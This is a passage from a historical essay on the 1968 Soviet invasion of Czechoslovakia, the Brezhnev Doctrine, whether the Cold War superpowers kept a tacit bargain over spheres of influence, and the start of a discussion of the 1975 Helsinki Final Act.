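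Johnson said that he would study the message and discuss it with Rusk in the morning. He told Dobrynin that he could rely on what Rusk had said in July. Then he asked about "his announcement", which the two governments were due to make at ten the next morning, that he would visit the Soviet Union in early October. He wanted to brief people over breakfast first. He also hoped to fix a date for missile talks in Geneva. The conversation moved on to the Texas flag and a grandchild due in the autumn, and Dobrynin left after 27 minutes, having heard no protest.

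The History News Network describes a consensus among historians that Johnson seemed more interested in his summit than in the invasion. In his defence, he was hard of hearing, and he told Nixon later that night that he "couldn't half understand" what Dobrynin said. But Walt Rostow had immediately summed up the message for him in plain English. The Presidential Recordings Program's *Lyndon B. Johnson and Richard M. Nixon on 20 August 1968* records Johnson calling the crisis "something [on] the order of Hungary" on the telephone and telling Nixon that a big country could not be expected to let a little one spit in its face.

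By then Johnson had met the National Security Council, and the mood had changed. Rusk thought the timing showed that the Soviets "hold the USA in contempt". Johnson called the invasion aggression and asked whether going ahead with the summit would seem to condone it. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw no military option: "We do not have the forces to do it." Vice President Hubert Humphrey concluded that "all you can do is snort and talk". At about 11.30 Rusk told Dobrynin that he could not reconcile the supposed invitation with broadcasts from Prague reporting that the president, the prime minister and Dubček had known nothing of the troops' arrival. *Operation Danube Reconsidered* recounts that Rusk also told him there would be no announcement about nuclear talks.

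Rusk and Johnson had been warned. RFE/RL found in released documents that the US embassy in Moscow had cabled in late July that Soviet military action was very likely. The timing still surprised them, because the Bratislava meeting had seemed to settle matters. Their surprise is good evidence against a prior deal. Johnson had arranged to announce a trip to the Soviet Union on the morning after the invasion, which he would not have done if he had approved it.

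### Brezhnev's story about Yalta

The strongest evidence for consent comes from a memoir, Mlynář (1980), *Nightfrost in Prague*. Zdeněk Mlynář was a reformist party secretary who flew to Moscow on 25 August to join the captive Dubček and the rest of the Czechoslovak leadership. In the talks there, Soviet officials mostly presented ultimatums. Late in the afternoon of 26 August, the Soviet Politburo and the Czechoslovaks finally sat down at one table. Dubček, who was ill and whose doctors had given him injections to get him through the meeting, attacked the invasion. Brezhnev replied angrily and without a script.

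Brezhnev complained that Dubček had appointed ministers and given speeches without his approval. He said that because Soviet soldiers had reached the Elbe in the war, the Soviet frontier now ran there, whether or not anyone was threatening it. He then said he had asked Johnson whether the United States still fully recognised the results of the Yalta and Potsdam conferences. According to Brezhnev, the reply came on 18 August and was that the United States did so without reservation for Czechoslovakia and Romania, but would want to talk about Yugoslavia. He asked the Czechoslovaks what help they still expected from anyone, and answered "Nothing" himself.

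Mlynář was in the room, so his account is good evidence of what Brezhnev said, even though he published it about a decade later. But he had no way of knowing what Johnson had said. Brezhnev wanted the Czechoslovak leaders to sign a document of surrender, and they were more likely to sign if they believed that nobody would help them.

The reply supposedly arrived on 18 August, the day after the Politburo approved the invasion, so it could at most have confirmed a decision already taken. Brezhnev also told the Czechoslovaks that he would have invaded even at the risk of war.

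The State Department's documentary volume on Eastern Europe includes no such question or answer, and it has no documents dated between 10 and 19 August. Such volumes are selective, so a private message could be missing. Even if Johnson did send one, he could truthfully have said that his government stood by Yalta without consenting to an invasion, because the three powers had promised free elections there. Brezhnev may have taken a routine assurance of that kind as permission to invade, or pretended to.

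Newspapers reported rumours of a deal within days of the invasion. On 23 August, the *Statement by the US Department of State on the events in Czechoslovakia* (1968) denied that the US had colluded with Moscow over spheres of influence. Rusk called the idea "ridiculous", according to an archived Radio Free Europe headline.

These denials prove little, because both superpowers would have denied an understanding whether or not they had one. *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence* (1983) explains that the United States could not admit to a practice that conflicted with the equality of sovereign states, and that the Soviet Union claimed to be acting for socialism rather than for itself. Many observers inferred an understanding anyway, partly because the United States had sent troops into the Dominican Republic in 1965 on similar grounds.

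### The warning over Romania

Washington's handling of Romania is a better test of Brezhnev's story. The Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had refused to join the invasion and loudly condemned it. On 23 August Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told Johnson's advisers that the Romanians had mobilised because they were afraid of being next. A cable of 24 August, released by the CIA (1968), records that Rusk asked Dobrynin about reports of an impending attack. Dobrynin replied that he knew of nothing of the kind and pointed to the warm greetings Moscow had just sent Romania for its national holiday.

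On 30 August Johnson responded to the continuing rumours in a speech in Texas. He mentioned talk that the Soviets might repeat their action elsewhere in Eastern Europe, though he did not name Romania, and said, "Let no one unleash the dogs of war." Late that evening Rusk reported by telephone that Dobrynin had again discounted the rumours, according to a summary of the LBJ Library's *Telephone conversation # 13350* (1968). The next day, Fojtek writes, Rusk warned Dobrynin against intervening in Romania and told him that West Berlin was a "state interest" of the United States.

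Johnson's warning makes Brezhnev's version hard to believe, at least as he told it. If Johnson had conceded Romania "without reservation" on 18 August, he reversed himself less than two weeks later. Dobrynin's denials would also have been an odd reply to a government that had already conceded the country.

Johnson's public warning over Romania is weak evidence that the United States protected anyone. Nobody has shown that Moscow was about to invade Romania, where Ceaușescu defied Soviet foreign policy but kept strict communist control at home. Johnson did not promise to defend the country. He seems to have asked the Soviets to stop at what they had already taken. He had given no similar public warning on behalf of the reformers in Prague in July, when it might have made Soviet leaders think harder about the consequences of invading.

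### The Brezhnev Doctrine

Moscow had justified the invasion by saying that the Czechoslovak government asked for it. The president, the prime minister and the party leader all denied this, so Soviet officials needed a justification that did not depend on an invitation. On 26 September the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda* published one, Sergei Kovalev's *The International Obligations of Socialist Countries* (1968).

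Kovalev granted that socialist peoples and their communist parties were free to choose their own path, provided that no decision damaged socialism at home, the interests of other socialist countries or the workers' movement worldwide. Each party therefore answered to all the others as well as to its own people. If Czechoslovakia had left the bloc, he argued, NATO troops might have come closer to the Soviet border and every socialist country would have suffered. He also argued that a country owed its independence to the bloc's strength, so by leaving, Czechoslovakia would have lost the sovereignty that its reformers talked about. By this reasoning, the invading armies were protecting Czechoslovak sovereignty. "They are not interfering in the country's internal affairs," he wrote, and he dismissed legal objections as "bourgeois law".

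Brezhnev restated the argument in Warsaw on 12 November. In the extract printed in *The Warsaw Treaty Organisation* (2011), he first said that the socialist states "emphatically oppose interference in the affairs of any states". He then said that when hostile forces tried to push a socialist country back towards capitalism, this became "a common problem, the concern of all socialist countries" (quoted on AZ Quotes from Matthew Ouimet's history of the doctrine). He called sending troops "an extraordinary step, dictated by necessity", according to a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

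Western commentators called this the Brezhnev Doctrine. It applied the principle of non-interference to the socialist bloc as a whole rather than to each state in it. The invasion therefore counted as the bloc's internal affair, while Western help for Czech reformers counted as outside interference. Moscow could keep demanding non-interference from the West without accepting any limit on its own conduct within the bloc. Moscow also decided when socialism was in danger, because, as Kramer notes, the doctrine held every communist country to Marxist-Leninist norms "as interpreted in Moscow".

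Kramer thinks the doctrine openly stated what Soviet leaders had believed since Stalin's time. Rusk called Kovalev's article a "naked doctrinal pretext" for intervention, and it could apply to Romania as easily as to Czechoslovakia. Brezhnev later denied that any such doctrine existed, but Moscow did not formally renounce it until 1989.

### What the invasion cost Moscow

The Soviets lost some things they wanted. Johnson never made his trip. The missile talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, more than a year later than Johnson had hoped, partly because Nixon took office in January and wanted to review American policy first. The US Senate put off ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until March 1969. The Security Council voted 13 to 2 to discuss the invasion, with only the Soviet Union and Hungary against. The large communist parties of Western Europe condemned the invasion,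 and Moscow had to postpone a world communist conference.

Western governments imposed no serious economic sanctions, and Johnson went back to pursuing his summit with Kosygin almost at once. On 16 September George Elsey, an aide at the Pentagon, noted that he and his colleagues had agreed that Johnson would write to Kosygin to revive the meeting "if the Czechs stay quiet for a week". Paul Nitze, the deputy defence secretary, angrily called the plan "asinine" and said it would throw away an advantage and wreck NATO. By then Dobrynin had asked Walt Rostow whether Washington would insist on a Soviet promise to withdraw from Czechoslovakia before the missile talks. Rostow said it would set no conditions, and Fojtek reports that Dobrynin was pleased to have so clear an answer.

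Washington gave up this condition and got nothing in return, although the Czechoslovak leaders had been hoping for it. Mlynář writes that he and his colleagues signed the Moscow Protocol, which ended their talks with the Soviet leaders, on 26 August because they thought they could still save part of their reforms. They expected most of the troops to leave by the end of the year, since the international outcry was so great that Moscow would want to calm things down. As hostages they could not bargain for more, and they had even agreed to have the invasion taken off the Security Council's agenda, so it was up to outsiders to press for withdrawal. An American demand might well have failed, but the worst it risked was a further delay to Washington's own talks with Moscow.

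In Europe the invasion strengthened NATO somewhat. The Soviets now had several hundred thousand troops in a country where they had previously stationed none, close to the Bavarian border. West Germany became more willing to spend money on defence. The US defence secretary, Clark Clifford, told the cabinet that the invasion might help prevent cuts to American forces in Europe. When the Soviet press claimed a right under the UN Charter to intervene in West Germany, the United States, Britain and France announced on 17 September that NATO would respond to any such intervention. In November NATO ministers warned that further Soviet intervention in Europe or the Mediterranean would cause a grave international crisis.

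All of this concerned places that the Soviets had not yet invaded. On 25 August Kiesinger called for a NATO summit, but two days earlier he had told his coalition partners that détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, should continue. Fojtek judges that Moscow limited the political damage from the invasion more than anyone might have expected. In *Was 1968 a Strategic Watershed of the Cold War?*, Vojtech Mastny objects to the quip, often credited to Johnson, that the invasion was "an accident on the road to détente". He thinks it changed the military strategy of both alliances. Both historians can be right, because a change in strategy did not help the people already under occupation.

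### The dead and the purges

Czechs and Slovaks did not fight as the Hungarians had. Radio broadcasters told them to stay calm, crowds argued with the soldiers, and the Communist Party held a secret congress in a Prague factory during the occupation. A group of pro-Soviet politicians failed to form a government, so Moscow had to negotiate with Dubček after all. By commonly cited counts, 137 Czechs and Slovaks had died and about 500 had been seriously injured by the end of the year. Some 70,000 people fled abroad soon after the invasion, and many more followed.

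František Kriegel, the one member of the delegation who refused to sign the Moscow Protocol, told the others that the Soviets could send him to Siberia or shoot him. The rest went home to govern under occupation. In October they signed a treaty that allowed Soviet troops to stay, and the last of them did not leave until 1991. In January 1969 a student, Jan Palach, burned himself to death to protest the country's growing resignation. Gustáv Husák, who according to Mlynář had helped the Soviet side during the talks, replaced Dubček as party leader that April. When crowds marked the first anniversary of the invasion, the country's own security forces suppressed the demonstrations and killed five people.

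Husák's purge relied more on dismissals than on prison. In 1970 party commissions questioned about 1.5 million members on their views of the invasion, and more than 300,000 lost their membership. Many also lost their professions, and universities often turned away their children. Courts jailed several dozen opponents in 1972, but the regime executed none of the reform leaders, whereas Kádár had executed Nagy. Dubček went to work for the forestry service in Slovakia. Mlynář studied beetles at a museum and emigrated in 1977 after helping to launch Charter 77, a human-rights movement.

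## Was there a bargain, or did the West only lack the means?

Western governments sent no troops to Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968. They may have been keeping a tacit bargain with Moscow, or they may have been unable to act, afraid to, or not concerned enough to try. Soviet conduct in Latin America helps compare these explanations, because there the United States was the dominant power and the Soviet Union the rival. Fear and distance account for most of the restraint on both sides. The two powers also came to follow common rules, but their clearest exchange was the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

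If a rival could have helped the people inside a sphere of influence but agreed to stay out in return for something it wanted more, the bargain left them worse off. Its promise took little from them if it could never have helped.

### What each explanation predicts

If the powers had a bargain, each would hold back because the other did, and a breach by one would free the other to interfere. A power that was only weak or afraid would do whatever it safely could, and more as the danger fell, regardless of how its rival behaved elsewhere. An indifferent power would do little even when helping was easy, unless it gained something for itself.

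| | Tacit bargain | Inability or fear | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each side's restraint depends on the other's | Restraint depends on the danger in each case | No link |
| Cheap forms of help | Rare, unless the bargain allows them | Common | Rare, unless they serve the giver |
| When the risk falls | Restraint continues | Help increases | Little changes |

These predictions overlap. *Squaring the Circle on Spheres of Influence* (O'Rourke and Shifrinson, 2022) argues that states can recognise a rival's sphere and still condemn its conduct there, provided they do not try to move the boundary. Protests and broadcasts therefore do not disprove a bargain. The paper also defines a sphere as an area where other states are "unwilling or unable" to challenge the dominant power, so a bargain may only confirm what one side could not have prevented. Churchill's concession of Romania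 in 1944 was close to this.

### Guatemala, 1954

President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala had legalised the communist party and begun a land reform that threatened the United Fruit Company, an American corporation. In June 1954 a force organised by the CIA and led by Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas invaded the country. Árbenz resigned within days, and Castillo Armas undid his reforms.

Latin American communists had been asking Moscow to help Árbenz. Getchell (2015), in *Revisiting the 1954 Coup in Guatemala*, found from Soviet party archives that Árbenz received a single shipment of outdated German weapons, which Czech fighters had captured during the Second World War. When the invasion began, the Guatemalan foreign minister urgently appealed to Moscow. Soviet delegates condemned the invasion at the United Nations and vetoed a proposal to refer it to the Organization of American States (OAS),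 the regional body where Washington had the most influence. Moscow sent no further material help. International law was not the obstacle, since a recognised government was asking for the help.

Getchell gives several reasons for this caution. Stalin had died the year before, and his successors were still fighting over power. They wanted better relations with the United States and did not want to provoke it. Some senior officials also believed that only communist parties were truly revolutionary, so they did not see a nationalist like Árbenz as a possible ally. None of these reasons involves trading Guatemala for a free hand in Eastern Europe. The wish for better relations comes closest to a bargain, but it was a general hope for American goodwill.

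Moscow's response to the coup also counts against a bargain. Getchell finds that the coup raised Soviet hopes for revolution in Latin America, because it made so many people there angry with Washington. Older accounts held that it convinced Soviet leaders that revolution was hopeless so close to the United States. Moscow expanded its propaganda in the region and tried to increase trade to make Latin American countries less dependent on the United States. A government that had conceded the region to its rival would have had little reason to do this.

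This limited help may have done Guatemalans more harm than good. Washington used the arms shipment as a pretext for the invasion. According to Getchell, the CIA and the State Department already had instructions to gather evidence of communist subversion from Guatemala, and to fabricate it if necessary. After the Soviet veto, the United States Information Agency told its overseas posts that the veto was one of several coordinated communist moves. In the Security Council, the American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, told his Soviet counterpart to "stay out of this hemisphere", according to Time's *Guatemala*.

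Lodge was more specific with America's allies. On 24 June he told the British and French delegates that they were free to support sending UN observers to the region. But if they took an independent line in an area vital to the United States, he said, Washington would feel entitled to do the same in areas vital to them, such as Egypt and Tunisia. Britain and France then abstained when the Council voted five to four against taking up Guatemala's complaint. The reciprocity was explicit, but it was between allies rather than rivals. Abstaining also gained Britain and France little, because the United States opposed their attack on Egypt two years later.

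### The Dominican Republic, 1965

In April 1965 Dominicans rose up to restore Juan Bosch, their democratically elected president, whom the army had overthrown in 1963. Four days later American forces intervened, and they soon occupied the whole country except downtown Santo Domingo, according to a summary of Gleijeses's *Hope Denied*. The United States told the Security Council that its troops had come to protect Americans and escort them to safety. By late June, according to UN Peacekeeping, 12,400 American troops were serving in an inter-American force alongside 1,700 soldiers from six Latin American countries.

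The Soviet Union condemned the American intervention in the Dominican Republic, and the UN Security Council discussed it under an agenda item based on a Soviet letter of 1 May. *The USSR, Cuba, and the UN in the 1965 Dominican Crisis* (Paranzino, 2025) describes the intervention as the largest mobilisation of American troops in Latin America in the twentieth century. Moscow's response was roughly the same as Washington's to the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

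Geography could have produced this symmetry without a bargain. American forces were close to Santo Domingo and Soviet forces were far away, while the reverse was true of Budapest and Prague. Each power protested the other's interventions but stopped short of fighting over them. Under a strict bargain, Moscow would have kept quiet about Santo Domingo, as Newsinger says it did about Athens in 1944. Its protests do not show that Soviet leaders cared much about the Dominicans, since condemning the United States also served Soviet propaganda.

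### How each power echoed the other

Although Soviet and American leaders denied having an understanding, they justified their interventions in similar words. On 2 May 1965 President Johnson said that the American goal was "to help prevent another Communist state in this hemisphere". The legal scholar Thomas Franck compared such statements with Soviet ones in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970). In August 1968 the Soviet delegate told the Security Council that events in Czechoslovakia concerned its people and the other socialist states, and were "a matter for them alone". The United States had taken much the same position in 1954, when it tried to keep Guatemala's complaint in the OAS.

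Franck and the political scientist Edward Weisband developed the comparison in their book *Word Politics* (1971). According to Brisk (1972), in *Word Politics Verbal Strategy Among the Superpowers*, they called the two crises "as symmetrical as a classical ballet", with the powers exchanging roles in the second. They argued that the broad language Washington used in 1965 made the Soviet invasion of 1968 more likely and weakened American objections to it. They named this the "echo phenomenon", in which a rival can use any principle a great power announces for its own sphere.

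Brisk, who reviewed the book, thought it gave words too much weight. If the Dominican intervention made people suspect that the superpowers were complicit, he wrote, the suspicion "arose primarily from the deed itself". He seems right about the decision to invade Czechoslovakia, since Soviet leaders feared losing an ally and had used force in Hungary nine years before Johnson spoke.

The parallel also goes back further than 1965. In March 1954, at a conference in Caracas, American diplomats persuaded most Latin American governments to declare that the international communist movement was a form of intervention in the Americas. Getchell points out that Washington would have had no legitimate basis for acting if it had admitted that Guatemalan communism was homegrown. The Brezhnev Doctrine later used the same argument, treating a reform movement inside Czechoslovakia as the work of hostile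 outsiders. The similarity does not prove that the two powers had an agreement, since each may have needed the same excuse to control its neighbours.

### Cuba as the exception

Fidel Castro took power in Cuba in 1959, and within two years the Soviet Union was buying sugar from Cuba and sending it arms. Some of the reasons for Soviet caution over Guatemala no longer applied. Nikita Khrushchev had won the struggle to succeed Stalin, and Soviet doctrine now favoured supporting nationalists in poorer countries. Castro also had a firmer hold on his country than Árbenz had, as he showed in April 1961 by defeating a CIA-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs. Moscow's restraint in Latin America ended when helping became more attractive, which is hard to explain if the restraint was part of a bargain.

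The United States did not respond to Soviet aid to Cuba by supporting revolts in Eastern Europe. That aid was already flowing when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in August 1961. *Superpower Cooperation in Eastern Europe* (Kanet, 1990) cites Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President Kennedy, who recalled that no responsible official in the United States, West Germany or West Berlin recommended tearing the Wall down by force. American restraint in Eastern Europe therefore did not depend on Soviet restraint in Cuba, because officials feared a war in Berlin in either case.

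In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba. To end the crisis, it removed them in return for an American promise not to invade the island and the secret removal of American missiles from Turkey. O'Rourke and Shifrinson suggest that this amounted to a tacit agreement about spheres of influence, in which each side accepted changes to the sphere it wanted. They add that the settlement included an understanding that the United States would oversee West Germany's military development.

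On this reading, the missile crisis produced a real exchange, but not a deal to stay out of each other's regions, because the United States agreed to tolerate a Soviet ally 90 miles from Florida. Cubans who opposed Castro lost the prospect of an American invasion without being consulted. Washington did not stop interfering altogether, since the CIA went on sponsoring sabotage in Cuba in 1963. Both sides were ready to bargain because they feared nuclear war.

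### The unspoken rules

Kanet thinks that by 1956 the superpowers had already established three rules in Eastern Europe through practice: neither should directly challenge the other's core interests, intervene in the other's sphere, or do anything likely to cause a direct military clash. He attributes these rules mainly to the fear of nuclear war, which American leaders felt even in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union could not yet reliably strike American territory.

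The historian John Lewis Gaddis listed similar rules in "The Long Peace", a 1986 essay on why the superpowers had not fought each other. Each side was to respect spheres of influence, avoid direct military confrontation, use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, prefer a predictable oddity such as divided Berlin to an unpredictable change, and not try to undermine the other side's leadership. *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, a review of his later book, describes these rules as having evolved gradually since 1945. Hoffmann (1987), in *Superpower Ethics*, also thought the rivals observed agreed rules, which kept order while allowing them to compete.

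Gaddis was explaining the peace between the great powers. International Policy Digest quotes him as saying it had by then lasted longer than any other such period in the century. His rules do not measure how well the people inside the spheres fared. The rule against undermining the other side's leadership is close to a promise of non-interference, but the superpowers often broke it in public. For example, American-funded radio stations criticised communist leaders every day.

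Paul Keal's *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance* (1983) is the fullest treatment of the idea of a tacit understanding. Hast, writing almost thirty years later, knew of no other study devoted to spheres of influence. Keal was less sure in a 1983 article, *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence*, where he wrote that "a decade ago" it had been possible to argue for such an understanding "with some confidence". By 1983 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, a country outside its recognised bloc, and the superpowers were quarrelling over Poland. Some of the newspaper columnists he cites accused the superpowers of breaking the rules, while others suspected them of planning a new carve-up. Keal did not give up the idea, and concluded in the book that spheres and understandings about them would remain part of international politics "for better or worse".

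West German policy in the 1960s is better evidence of a rule than the absence of a war is. According to Kanet, West Germany began building direct relations with Eastern European states in 1966, partly to loosen their ties to Moscow and isolate East Germany. Soviet leaders made their opposition clear by invading Czechoslovakia. From 1969 a new government under Willy Brandt in effect cleared its plans with Moscow before approaching the smaller states. West Germany could still have approached them directly, and diplomacy carried little risk of war. It changed its behaviour because it had learned what Moscow would accept and wanted agreements with it.

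Other cases are harder to fit to any of the explanations. After Tito broke with Stalin in 1948, the United States gave Yugoslavia economic and military support, so it did care about Soviet control of the region. But it was helping an independent communist government, not that government's opponents. In 1989 and 1990, as communist rule collapsed and the danger of Soviet intervention faded, American officials announced that they would not take unilateral advantage of the changes. If fear alone had restrained Washington, its policy should have become bolder. However, Eastern Europeans were already getting what Washington wanted for them, and American officials had good reason not to embarrass Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who was allowing the changes.

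### The bargain as a repeated game

Rivals can keep an agreement that no court enforces if each expects to lose more later than it gains by cheating now. In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two powers, A and B, each control a sphere. In every round, each decides whether to support dissidents in the other's sphere. A power gains 2 from giving this support and loses 5 when its rival supports dissidents in its sphere.

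| | B abstains | B supports A's dissidents |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −5, B gets 2 |
| A supports B's dissidents | A gets 2, B gets −5 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If the two powers play only once, each does better by supporting the other's dissidents, because this adds 2 to its score whatever the other does. Both end up with −3, although they would each have scored 0 if neither had supported the other's dissidents.

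Suppose instead that the game goes on indefinitely. Both powers abstain until one of them breaks the deal, and from then on each permanently supports the other's dissidents. Let *w* be the weight that a power gives to the next round relative to the present one. It ranges from near 0, for a power that hardly cares about the future, to near 1, for a power that cares about the next round almost as much as this one.

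A power that keeps the deal gets 0 in every round. A power that breaks it gets 2 now and −3 in every later round, which is worth in total:

2 − 3*w* − 3*w*² − 3*w*³ − … = 2 − 3*w*/(1 − *w*)

Keeping the deal is at least as good if this total is no higher than 0:

3*w*/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2
3*w* ≥ 2 − 2*w*
*w* ≥ 2/5 = 0.4

The powers can keep up mutual non-interference if each gives the next round at least 40 per cent of the weight of the present one. This threshold is what a power gains by supporting people in its rival's sphere, divided by what it loses when the rival does the same in its own. Governments that expect to stay in power and face the same rival for decades should easily meet it.

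This calculation leaves out the losses of the dependent population. The loss of 5 falls on the rulers whose opponents receive outside help. The threshold is 0.4 whether people inside the sphere lose a newspaper or their lives when that help ends. Their losses affect the result only if the rival power cares about them, which would make supporting them worth more than 2 to that power. If each power valued giving this support at 4, the threshold would rise to 0.8, and if each valued it at more than 5, neither would want the deal.

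Breaches had milder consequences in history than in the game. Soviet support for Castro was a serious breach of mutual abstention, yet it did not end American caution in Eastern Europe. Real governments can retaliate in proportion, or only in the place where the breach occurred, and they often cannot tell whether a secret breach has happened.

### Why non-interference can have a price

Now suppose B has little to fear from dissidents, so A's support for them lowers B's payoff by only 1. If both powers support each other's dissidents, A still gets −3 per round, but B gets 2 − 1 = 1. B prefers this to the 0 it would get if both abstained, so it will not agree to abstain without getting something in return.

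A can change this with a side payment, a concession on another subject that makes a bargain acceptable to the side that gains less from it. B needs a concession worth at least 1 per round to do as well as it does under mutual support. A would concede up to 3, the amount it now loses. Any amount between 1 and 3 leaves both better off.

The payment must also keep each side from cheating, which narrows the range. Suppose A could stop paying and support B's dissidents in the same round, and B could take a payment and then support A's dissidents. With *w* at 0.9, the payment would have to be between about 1.2 and 2.5 per round. If *w* fell below about 0.74, no payment would keep both sides from cheating.

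A government that rules without consent usually has more to fear from foreign support for its opponents than one that voters can replace. It should therefore be the one that offers money or other concessions in return for non-interference. According to Kanet, Henry Kissinger's policy of détente in the early 1970s largely accepted Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe as one of the concessions needed for "taming" Soviet conduct elsewhere. In the game's terms, Moscow would offer restraint in other regions in return for Western restraint in Europe. The Berlin negotiations that ended in 1971 also linked different subjects. Western governments wanted practical improvements in and around the city, while Moscow wanted recognition for East Germany and a European security conference.

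Such trades are older than the Cold War. O'Rourke and Shifrinson note that the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe regularly asked for territory as compensation when the balance of power shifted, for example at the Congress of Berlin in 1878. Then, too, the people who lived in the territory suffered much of the harm.

### What the evidence can and cannot settle

The record is enough to reject a strict bargain covering every form of help, because both powers kept up their protests and propaganda. It is also evidence that indifference was not the whole explanation, though both powers had higher priorities. Latin America ranked last among the regions Moscow considered strategically vital, and Kanet judges that American interests in Eastern Europe were real but secondary.

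Fear is much harder to separate from a tacit understanding in decisions about using force. In Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Guatemala and the Dominican Republic, the dominant power was also far stronger locally, so its rival would probably have stayed out with or without an understanding. A better test would be a case where the rival could have intervened fairly safely and did not. Greece in December 1944 comes closest, but Stalin still had a war to finish alongside the British.

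The choice of cases may mislead. In *The Long Peace* (2002), which reconsiders the period Gaddis had named, Siverson and Ward warn that selection bias has affected research on that period. Scholars of spheres mostly study interventions that went ahead. They say less about any that a dominant power called off for fear of its rival's response, and such cases would show that the rival's promise to stay out had value.

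Secrecy also makes restraint hard to confirm, because a government may have interfered without being discovered. In 1972 Brisk took the Nixon administration's "low-key reaction" to Salvador Allende, the socialist president of Chile, as a hopeful sign that the United States was becoming more tolerant in its own sphere. A Senate committee later established that the CIA had tried to stop Allende from taking office in 1970.

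These uncertainties matter more for money, publicity and diplomacy, which a rival could usually provide, than for troops, which it could seldom have sent safely. According to Kanet, American representatives in Romania in 1944 and 1945 were not allowed to meet local politicians in case this caused conflict with the Soviets. Romanians lost a form of help the United States could have given, whether Washington was keeping a bargain or only being careful.

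## Did the Helsinki Accords confirm the division of Europe or weaken it?

The leaders of 33 European states, the United States and Canada signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) in Helsinki on 1 August. Moscow had wanted a settlement of the Second World War that would make its sphere permanent. It got a promise that nobody would change Europe's frontiers by force, which other treaties had already largely given it. The communist governments made promises about human rights and travel that they had little intention of keeping. The accords did weaken the division of Europe, but only after ten years or more, once a Soviet leader wanted to honour them. Until then, many of the people who quoted them went to prison.

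### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security conference in 1954, and Brezhnev revived the idea in the late 1960s. According to an American paper in the Ford Library, the Soviets saw the declaration of principles as the central document and were especially anxious for an unambiguous rule against violating frontiers by force. The historian Michael Cotey Morgan, who used archives in eight countries for his book *The Final Act* (2018), thinks Brezhnev also had a domestic purpose. In a roundtable on the book, reposted as Diplomatizzando's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), he argues that governments in both blocs had lost legitimacy by the late 1960s, and that Brezhnev hoped to restore his by bringing peace. Brezhnev said, "If Helsinki is held, then I can die."

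Moscow had much of what it wanted before the talks began, because West Germany had accepted the post-war frontiers in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970. Snyder, in *Jerry, Don't Go*, faults President Gerald Ford's administration for never making this clear to Americans. The conference offered Moscow the signatures of the other participants, including the United States, and a grand ceremony.

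The nine members of the European Community negotiated as a group and asked for most of what Moscow disliked. According to Preston's *Heresy from Lesser Voices*, a review of Morgan's book, the West Europeans and Canadians wanted to get beyond the Cold War, while Kissinger, like the Soviets, wanted to stabilise it. Their hardest demand was for people and information to move more freely between East and West, which they saw as both a right and a weapon. Charles de Gaulle had expected the communist bloc to become less communist as more people and ideas crossed the continent.

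Kissinger, by now secretary of state, feared that these demands would disrupt his arms-control talks. He complained that the allies were "getting totally obnoxious" and worked privately with Soviet diplomats to weaken some of the demands. On its own, the United States would probably have settled for much less on behalf of people in the Soviet sphere. The clauses on travel and information came largely from smaller Western states, which had fewer deals of their own with Moscow to protect.

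Preparatory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1972, and the main negotiation ran in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975. The diplomats sorted their proposals into three "baskets": security, economic and scientific cooperation, and humanitarian questions. Every state had a veto. Soviet negotiators repeated their positions for months, hoping to wear the others down, as they had in talks on nuclear arms. Western delegations guessed that Brezhnev was in more of a hurry, so they waited. Morgan thinks the Soviets could have embarrassed the West by answering its demand for the freedom to emigrate with a demand for the freedom to immigrate, which no NATO government could have granted.

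Soviet leaders understood the danger in the humanitarian basket. Morgan describes their concessions as a calculated risk, since they assumed that state sovereignty would protect them and that they would carry out only the parts that suited them. Some even hoped the accords would help reform the country. Morgan includes in this group Yuri Andropov, formerly at the Budapest embassy and by then head of the KGB, and the chief Soviet negotiator, Anatoly Kovalev (not the Kovalev who defended the 1968 invasion in *Pravda*). Vladislav Zubok adds that Andropov thought Soviet society would need at least another decade before it could cope with so much openness.

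Many histories describe Helsinki as a deal in which the West accepted the Soviet frontiers in exchange for commitments on human rights. Morgan calls this a myth, because the West never agreed that the frontiers were permanent, and he claims that the West prevailed on every significant point. Preston thinks Morgan goes too far, since the Soviets signed the humanitarian clauses only because they believed, correctly for several years, that nobody could enforce them.

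### Frontiers and alliances

The Final Act opens with ten principles for relations between states. In Principle III, the signatories call one another's frontiers "inviolable" and promise never to assault them. Moscow had wanted the frontiers to be unchangeable, but Principle I allows states to change them "by peaceful means and by agreement", which left open the reunification of Germany.

Principle I also recognises every state's right to choose its own political system, to belong or not to belong to an alliance, and to be neutral. By signing, Moscow conceded on paper that Hungary had been entitled to leave the Warsaw Pact and declare itself neutral in 1956.

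But these rights belong to states, and a government that depended on Soviet support was unlikely to use them against Moscow. Principle VIII goes further by recognizing the right of peoples to determine their political status "when and as they wish", but it gives them no way to do so if their own government refuses to hold a free election.

### Non-intervention between enemies and between allies

Principle VI comes closest to a promise of non-interference. The signatories undertook to refrain from any intervention, "direct or indirect, individual or collective", in one another's internal or external affairs. Soviet diplomats later relied on this broad wording when Western delegates criticised the Soviet Union's treatment of dissidents. But the rest of the principle deals with armed intervention, coercion, and help for terrorism or for "subversive or other activities directed towards the violent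 overthrow of the regime". It does not mention peaceful criticism or support for peaceful opponents of a regime.

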